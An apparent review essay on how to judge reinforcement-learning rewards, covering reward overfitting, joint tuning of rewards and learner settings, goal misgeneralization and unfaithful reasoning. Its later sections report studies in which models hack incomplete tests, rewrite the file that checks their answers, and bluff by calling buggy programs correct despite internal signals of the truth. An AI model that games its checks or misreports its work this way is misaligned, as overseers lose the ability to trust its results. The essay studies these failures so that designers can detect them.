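Training a generative reward model to judge better can also produce better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies reached higher peak ratings with trained reward models than with off-the-shelf ones, though one policy's rating later fell sharply. The most accurate version of a reward model did not always train the best policy.

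A benchmark may also predict policy performance better if it tests the same preferences that will be used to grade the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. Reward models' scores on these pairs predicted results better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences did, both after best-of-N sampling and after PPO. Some of this advantage is built in, because the researchers used the same kind of personal criteria to write the pairs and to grade the policies.

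## How the verdict on a reward changes with the learner

Under the policy standard, a reward's score depends on the learner, including its starting policy and training budget. If scores don't carry over from one learner to another, a designer who changes the algorithm, its settings or the length of training has to test every reward again. This is probably the most serious objection to the policy standard, and Booth and colleagues tested it directly.

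### Overfitting a reward

In supervised learning, a model overfits if it does well on its training data and poorly on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards, with learning contexts in place of data. A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment, which is everything needed to train a policy except the reward. Suppose a designer tries out rewards in a few contexts $D_1$ but cares about a larger distribution of contexts $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

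$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

where $M(\tau)$ is the task measure for a trajectory $\tau$. The first reward wins in the contexts the designer tried, and the second wins across all the contexts that matter. Whether a reward is overfit therefore depends on *D*. If the designer will only ever use $D_1$, no reward can be overfit to it.

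Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in a version of Hungry Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They removed rewards that plainly favored staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward ten times, for 2,000 episodes each time, and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. A reward that agents learn slowly from therefore scores lower, even if the final policy is good.

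They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further trials, agents trained on this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. This may be because a constant reward of −1 adds up to −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, so the agent's estimates take much longer to settle at the higher discount factor.

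Agents with neural networks take 3 to 11 minutes each to train, too long for 5,196 rewards, so Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. They trained agents with Q-learning, DDQN (a variant of DQN), A2C (an actor-critic method) and PPO, then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare how the algorithms ranked the rewards. Ties aside, this is the share of pairs of rewards that two algorithms rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

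| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
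| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that the two learners order about 54% of pairs the same way, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. With ten runs per reward, much of the order among rewards that work about equally well is due to chance. The rank correlation between two batches of runs with identical settings would show how much, but the published table doesn't include it. The retests of single rewards are better evidence. One reward at first averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is a smaller gap but still about ninefold.

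One result favors the fidelity standard. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task measure itself, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues had found that this kind of reward did very poorly with their Q-learning agent.

### How practitioners design rewards

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design rewards. The participants were mostly doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

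Participants tried four rewards on average. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the task measure alone.

The researchers found overfitting among 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easiest placements of food and water. DDQN averaged 138,092 steps without hunger on a reward that one participant tried, but 1,031 on the reward that participant later submitted, which used much larger numbers.

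This 68% is hard to interpret because the study used a looser test than the formal definition. It counted a reward as overfit if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, any of the participant's other rewards beat it by 20,000 steps, which is only four steps per episode. A submitted reward could be counted as overfit and still be the best on average. The test also left out the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited only that learner from one that was simply a bad choice.

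The other main finding doesn't depend on a learner. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and found that 53% of participants had written a reward whose best policy failed the task for some placement of the food and water. For 17%, the best policy failed even when the food and water were in neighboring corners.

One participant assigned a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. In the 4 × 4 grid that most participants used, the food and water can be nine steps apart. Thirst takes about ten steps to return, so a visit to the food earns roughly 10 × 0.5 = 5 more than staying at the water. But the agent loses about 0.55 per step on the thirsty walk back, or 5 in total, and on 61% of trips it gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to stay by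 the water and go hungry. When the food is only three steps away, the agent loses 1.65 on the walk back, so the trip is worthwhile.

Participants probably made such mistakes because 83% of them chose each state's reward by asking how good that state was. Rewards add up over time, so a modest reward for a state the agent can stay in may outweigh a large one that is hard to reach, but only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

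Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learner. The first reward has to be faithful to the designer's utility, and the second has to produce good policies. Booth and colleagues also point out that searches such as AutoRL usually fix the reward before tuning anything else, which may miss the best combination of reward and other settings.

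### Tuning the reward and the settings together

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped some of these combinations in Lunar Lander by pairing a setting of PPO, such as the discount factor, with the weight of one term in the reward. They tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents per combination, or 100,000 agents for each pair.

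The best weight for the lander's distance from the pad depended strongly on PPO's settings. The best weight for its speed depended on them only weakly, and the best weight for tilting was near zero almost regardless of the settings. So some parts of a reward may carry over between learners much better than others.

They then compared three searches with equal budgets: one over the reward's weights, one over the learner's settings and one over both. The scores below are medians on each task's own measure, which is distance traveled for the two walking robots and dirt removed for the wiping arm.

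| Task and algorithm | Default values | Reward tuned | Settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On the humanoid, tuning both the reward and the learner's settings gave clearly better results than tuning either one alone. Tuning only the settings beat tuning only the reward with PPO, while the reverse was true with SAC, another actor-critic method. On the ant and the wiping task, most of the improvement came from tuning the settings.

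A designer who had searched only over rewards for the PPO ant would have concluded that the default reward couldn't be improved, when the problem was the learner's settings. The joint search usually matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget, so searching the larger space took little extra computation. Each search still used as much computation as 80 full training runs with SAC or 133 with PPO.

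### How long to train

The length of training can also reverse a comparison between two rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, language models learned to write stories. A judge model compared two stories at a time, and training made the language model more likely to write the preferred one. A larger reference model, trained to predict Reddit votes on stories, rated the results on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess.

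One comparison used two 4-billion-parameter judges that both reasoned before choosing. The trained judge agreed with the reference model on about 83% of test pairs, and the untrained one on 60%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. A designer would prefer the trained judge if they stopped at the peak, but the untrained one if they compared the policies at step 460.

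On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 41 points means winning about 56% of comparisons, so the final difference is small. The fall from the peak is much larger, since the policy at its best would beat its final version about 85% of the time. Saving the best version avoids the loss, but the designer needs a measure other than the judge's own scores to identify it.

The best time to stop training also depended on the size of the policy. With the trained reasoning judge, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked near step 130 and one with 4 billion peaked near step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended.

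The best choice of judge may also depend on the policy's size. Judges trained to give only a verdict were less accurate than those trained to reason first, but policies trained with them reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The verdict-only judge led by about 300 points with the largest policy, while the reasoning judge was slightly ahead with the smallest, by a margin that could easily be noise. All these ratings come from one reference model. A different judge preferred the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the result.

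### Why a stronger learner can do worse

A learner picks the policy with the highest reward among those it can find. If $\Pi_L$ is the set of policies that learner *L* can find, training ideally produces

$$\pi_L = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_L} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$$

where $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the expected return under the reward used for training. A stronger learner has a larger set to choose from, so its proxy return is at least as high. Its return under the designer's utility can be lower, because the added policies may include one that scores well on the proxy and badly on everything else. If the reward matches the designer's utility, this can't happen.

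Suppose 20 cars are driving along a highway at 30 meters per second, and one more is waiting to merge. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the average speed of all 21 cars. A clumsy merge slows everyone to 25, and a smooth one slows everyone to 28. A learner that goes from clumsy to smooth merging raises the average speed and shortens the commutes. But if the waiting car never merges, it never finishes its commute, while the other 20 keep driving at 30 and the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. A learner that discovers this gets a slightly higher reward than it would by merging smoothly.

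Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that small neural networks in a traffic simulator learned to merge cars, while larger ones stopped the merging cars to keep the average speed high. Stopping a car doesn't seem harder than merging it, so the small networks could probably have represented the stopping policy but didn't find it in training.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four environments, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Under five of the rewards, stronger agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly, at a threshold where the agents switched to a different kind of behavior. A designer who had tested the reward on a series of agents just below the threshold would have seen little warning.

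They also made agents stronger in three other ways, each in one environment. Longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward in an Atari game. More precise control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More frequent testing for infections in a simulated epidemic had a similar but smaller effect.

These weren't wildly wrong rewards. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even on the behavior of fully trained agents. Nor did strength always do harm. One reward for the Atari game Riverraid paid the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. (Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start.)

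### Newer evidence from language models

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Tests on language models since then have given mixed results.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that a program could exploit in three ways. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but fewer than 10% of a complete set. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

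The training budget also matters a great deal for the largest of these models. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 while its score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. Beigi and colleagues later switched a copy to the complete tests for 80 steps, and hacking almost disappeared. When they switched it back to the incomplete tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time.

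Other experiments don't show larger models doing worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with a weak grader to answer medical questions. The share of new credit that the models hadn't earned rose by about 25 percentage points at every size, but a stronger panel of graders rated the larger models' answers higher. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap.

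The *SpecBench* comparison covers finished models that differ in many ways besides strength. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against inferring an effect of scale from such comparisons. Beigi and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing models within one family, but they left the exploits open on purpose, and the smallest model may just have been too weak to find them.

A model's training history can matter more than its size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles and let them rewrite the file that checked their answers. The reward depended mainly on passing the check. Two models learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, while the other six got better at the puzzles, so the same reward was good for six models and bad for two when judged by the policies it produced.

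Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 of another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After further training on the same reward, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated. The smaller models cheated less than most of the larger ones.

Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect how soon it exploits a flaw in its reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus to the reward for answers containing the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned first started using the word sooner than those that didn't, although both ended up using it almost all the time.

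A stronger learner gets better both at the real task and at finding flaws in the reward. Which improvement changes its behavior more probably depends on how hard the task is and how hard the flaws are to exploit. If the learner can already solve most of the problems honestly, a loophole adds little reward. If the problems are hard and the loophole is easy to exploit, as in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, more capable learners may mostly learn to use the loophole.

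### Averaging over learners

A defender of the policy standard can reply that many designers need only one policy. If they train it once, check it and never use the reward again, it doesn't matter whether the reward would have worked for another learner. Overfitting matters if someone reuses the reward, and Knox and colleagues raised this concern about designing rewards by trial and error.

For rewards that will be reused, the policy standard can average the score over a distribution of learning contexts, which is how Booth and colleagues define the best reward. Their definition extends the optimal reward problem by averaging over algorithms and settings as well as environments.

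The first problem is computing time. Testing all 5,196 rewards with the three neural-network algorithms, ten times each, would take 155,880 training runs. At 3 to 11 minutes per run, that is between 11 months and more than three years on one machine, even though the world has only a few dozen squares. For one kind of failure, reward hacking, *SimHack* (2026) suggests a method that needs less computation. It uses a few reference runs to predict when a new training recipe will lead to frequent hacking. The prediction can only be approximate, since even repeated runs of the same recipe start hacking at different times.

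Averaging across learners can also select a reward that is not the best for any individual learner. Suppose reward A scores 90 with one learner and 10 with another, B scores 10 and 90, and C scores 60 with both. C has the highest average if the learners are weighted equally, but a designer who uses only the first learner loses 30 points by choosing C over A. If the first learner has 80% of the weight, A has the highest average, at 74. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight each learner should get, which no experiment can determine.

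Some rewards also work for learners other than the one they were chosen for. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which learned rewards also helped other kinds of agents. Metoyer's search used 1,560 training runs to choose a bonus for events such as picking up an object or opening a door. On a new task, agents with this bonus did better than agents with the task reward alone, although only four of 20 runs solved the task. With a hand-designed bonus for events specific to the task, all 20 runs solved it.

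Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that let the agent collect the bonus immediately. The average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%, below that of agents with no bonus. No environment in the search had contained such an action, so the search couldn't have selected against rewards that fail when one is available. Averaging over today's learners has the same limitation if a stronger learner later finds a policy that none of them could.

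A reward chosen for fidelity can also fail to transfer. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy that is best under a reward inferred from someone's behavior may be wrong after even a slight change in the discount factor or the rules of the environment.

A designer can also fit a reward to each learner as it trains, instead of using a single reward for all of them. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) score rewards by how much they should improve the current policy, and use the score to choose a new reward at each round. The simplest form of the score is high if the reward favors actions that are better than the learner's usual choice, in states that both the learner and a good policy visit. Computing it requires no training runs or knowledge of the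 learner's algorithm, but it does require a target policy that already does the task well and estimates of how good each action is. A designer facing a new task usually has neither.

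## What can go wrong when trained policies are the test

Under the policy standard, averaging a reward's score over many learners still requires a task measure to score them with. The task measure is also a statement of what the designer wants, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward.

### The regress argument

A defender of the fidelity standard can turn this into a general objection. If designers shouldn't trust a reward until they have graded the policies it trains, they also shouldn't trust the grades until they have checked the task measure behind them. Checking that measure by its results requires a second measure, which needs checking too. The regress ends only when the designer accepts some measure because it matches what they want, which is the fidelity standard again. A designer who had such a measure could presumably train on it.

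That last step doesn't follow, because a measure can be exactly right and still give a learner nothing to learn from, like the reward for opening the 20-choice lock. A task measure only has to rank finished policies, so it can be zero for every failure, take hours to compute or consist of a person watching a video. In most of the searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the learner trained 40 policies for a million steps each. One person could watch 40 short videos in an afternoon but couldn't assign 40 million rewards by hand. The designer still needs a faithful measure, but the policy standard lets them apply it where it is easiest to supply.

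A critic can answer that a search over rewards also optimizes the task measure, though less directly than the learner optimizes the reward. Choosing one policy out of 40 is weak optimization, since the choice carries at most $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3, bits of information. The search receives more information if a language model sees the scores and rewrites the rewards after every round. The harder the search optimizes, the more likely the chosen policy is to have benefited from some error in the measure.

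### Lucky winners

The simplest error is the luck that makes the winner of a search look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. For equally good candidates and normally distributed noise, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected lead of the best of *n* scores, in standard deviations, as

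$$(0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$$

This gives about 2.2 standard deviations for 40 candidates, 2.97 for the 400 that Eureka tested per task, and 3.57 for the 3,240 in Hungry Thirsty. Increasing the search tenfold, from 40 to 400 candidates, therefore adds less than one standard deviation of false improvement.

Usually the candidates do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this with a true quality that varies by a standard deviation of *s* and independent measurement noise of *e*. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the other candidates is

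$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If *s* and *e* are both 5 points, the best of 40 will lead the average by about 15 points, and about half of that lead will disappear on a retest.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. These loops selected instructions instead of rewards, but the selection step is the same. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

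A reward search needs new training runs as well as new test episodes, because a policy can also do well through a lucky training run. But even these won't correct a flawed measure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a predictive model is accurate on past data and the analysts properly hold out part of the data, yet the option they choose for its best predicted result has an actual performance of zero. The model's errors are in a region with little past data, and optimizing its predictions selects an option from that region.

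### What the human raters saw

The BIRD researchers checked their own task measures by watching the policies. Two of them rated a total of 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored completion (whether the policy did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). On the clips they both rated, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 clips, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17.

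The clearest problem was with the humanoid robot. The benchmark's reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, a speed close to 1 meter per second and gentle use of the motors. It doesn't require the robot to take steps or face forward. Most of the search methods used this reward as their task measure when ranking candidates. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots mostly flailed, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

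Reinforcement learning could have caused this, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backward, and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the best learned policies, so the reference reward is at fault regardless of the learner.

A designer who only wants the robot to cover ground might accept an ugly gait, but a policy for a robot arm that scratches a patient's itch is harder to excuse. The policy earned at least 75% of its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored badly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences, so that second measure would have caught the problem.

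People who judge a policy by watching it can also miss things. On the tasks where a robot assists a person, the raters gave an average completion score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark gave 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark's score was higher, at 0.33 compared with the raters' 0.10.

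Replacing the people with a model may make this worse. For policies with low benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ones. For high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. Some of that gap may come from errors in the benchmark. But a judge that gets less accurate as policies improve is a poor guide for a search, which spends its later rounds choosing among good policies.

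### A coin at the end of the level

A task measure can be correct on every test episode and still not show what the policy does elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the coin experiment mentioned earlier, which used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. If the designer wants the agent to get coins, this reward is faithful.

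In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal.

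"The end of the level" could mean the wall or the right-hand side. To find out which, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them.

A designer looking only at success rates could easily misread this failure as partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%.

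More varied training fixed most of the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The test levels need the same variety, and a few unusual ones may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much return a policy with the wrong goal can lose. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of the levels, the policy's average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1%, it loses at most 0.01, which a designer could easily mistake for noise between training runs.

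In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. Methods that trained more on the levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible return worked when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1%. These methods need a reward that is right in the unusual levels, so they rely on its fidelity in the cases a designer is least likely to have checked.

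Policies can also differ because of earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape in a maze, or first one and then another, and then gave each agent 276 choices between two objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A simple ranking of the objects predicted the more common choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, although training had never rewarded one object over another in such pairs. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second, which a score on the second task alone wouldn't show.

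The ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level has a counterpart in language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on perfectly accurate labels to judge whether code is correct. The agent might learn to predict the truth or to predict what a human engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on code that fools the engineer.

### Right answers with poor reasoning

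When a reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models' reasoning gets better along with their answers. They used two measures:

- Causal importance: cut the reasoning off at different points, make the model answer immediately, and see how much the probability of its original answer changes. If it hardly changes, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.
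- Sufficiency: remove the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model. If that model gives the same answer with and without the original question, the reasoning is sufficient.

Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

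This matters a lot if people are supposed to check the reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct answers. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues could mostly fix it by adding either measure to the reward, which usually raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Fine-tuning on 64 examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning also helped. A defender of the fidelity standard would recommend adding a missing preference to the reward, but here the researchers had to test trained models to find out what was missing.

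### Rewards that teach bluffing

A reward can also train a model to give answers that it has enough information to recognize as wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No set of tests can prove an ordinary program correct, so a model rewarded based on tests is also rewarded for answering "correct" when the tests miss a bug. To simulate missed bugs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the answer "correct" on every program.

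Let *b* be the reward for "correct", *r* the reward for a valid counterexample and *p* the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. On a buggy program, bluffing earns *b* for certain and an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. GRPO favors whichever answer earns more within the group, so honesty should survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For one model, *p* was 0.735, so the reward for a counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". When it was about 1.29 times as large, the model reported at most 3% of the bugs after training. Making the reward for bug reports much larger caused the opposite problem. With *pr/b* at 3, two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. With *pr/b* at 2, both models reported bugs without this side effect.

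The threshold depends on *p*, so the same reward can make one model honest and another dishonest. On logic puzzles with a similar reward, the original model stayed mostly honest in none of three runs, while a copy first trained to give valid proofs stayed mostly honest in all three.

Bottman and Oblomkov call the false answers bluffs partly because the models' internal activity still carried information about whether a statement followed from the given facts. Before training on a set of easier puzzles, they fitted a simple classifier to detect this from the model's internal activity. In ten models that had stopped answering honestly, the same classifier still ranked a statement that followed above one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time.

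A designer who graded these models by their training reward would find nothing wrong, because a bluff always earns reward. Grading them on programs with known bugs would expose the problem immediately. The designer could also have predicted the problem from the reward, but only after measuring *p*, which is a property of the learner.

### Checks before trusting the result

A defender of the policy standard would first train new policies on the winning reward and grade them in new situations, with a measure the search never used. This deals with luck and can catch failures like the scratching arm's. But if the designer keeps using the new measure to choose between rewards, it becomes part of the search, and its errors get exploited too.

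As a next check, people can watch the policies, ideally with readings such as contact force shown next to the video. In the BIRD study, human review also exposed camera angles that hid the outcome from the model judge, and the researchers re-rendered those clips. Reviewing only the clips that raters feel unsure about probably isn't enough, because low-confidence ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as medium-confidence ones, though the sample was too small to settle this.

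A defender of the fidelity standard would also want to try stronger learners, since some of Pan and colleagues' agents exploited a flaw only once they were capable enough. An easier version of this test is to write a bad policy by hand, like the backward hopper. If a person can find a policy that scores well but plainly fails the task, a stronger learner may find one too, though a person's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that a learner won't.

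Finally, the designer can read the reward function and the task measure, which takes minutes and doesn't require training a policy. This would have shown that the walking reward leaves out steps, and that the programming reward is given for "correct" without checking it. It wouldn't have helped with the coin, because nothing was wrong with that reward, and the designer could find the policy's fault only by moving the coin.
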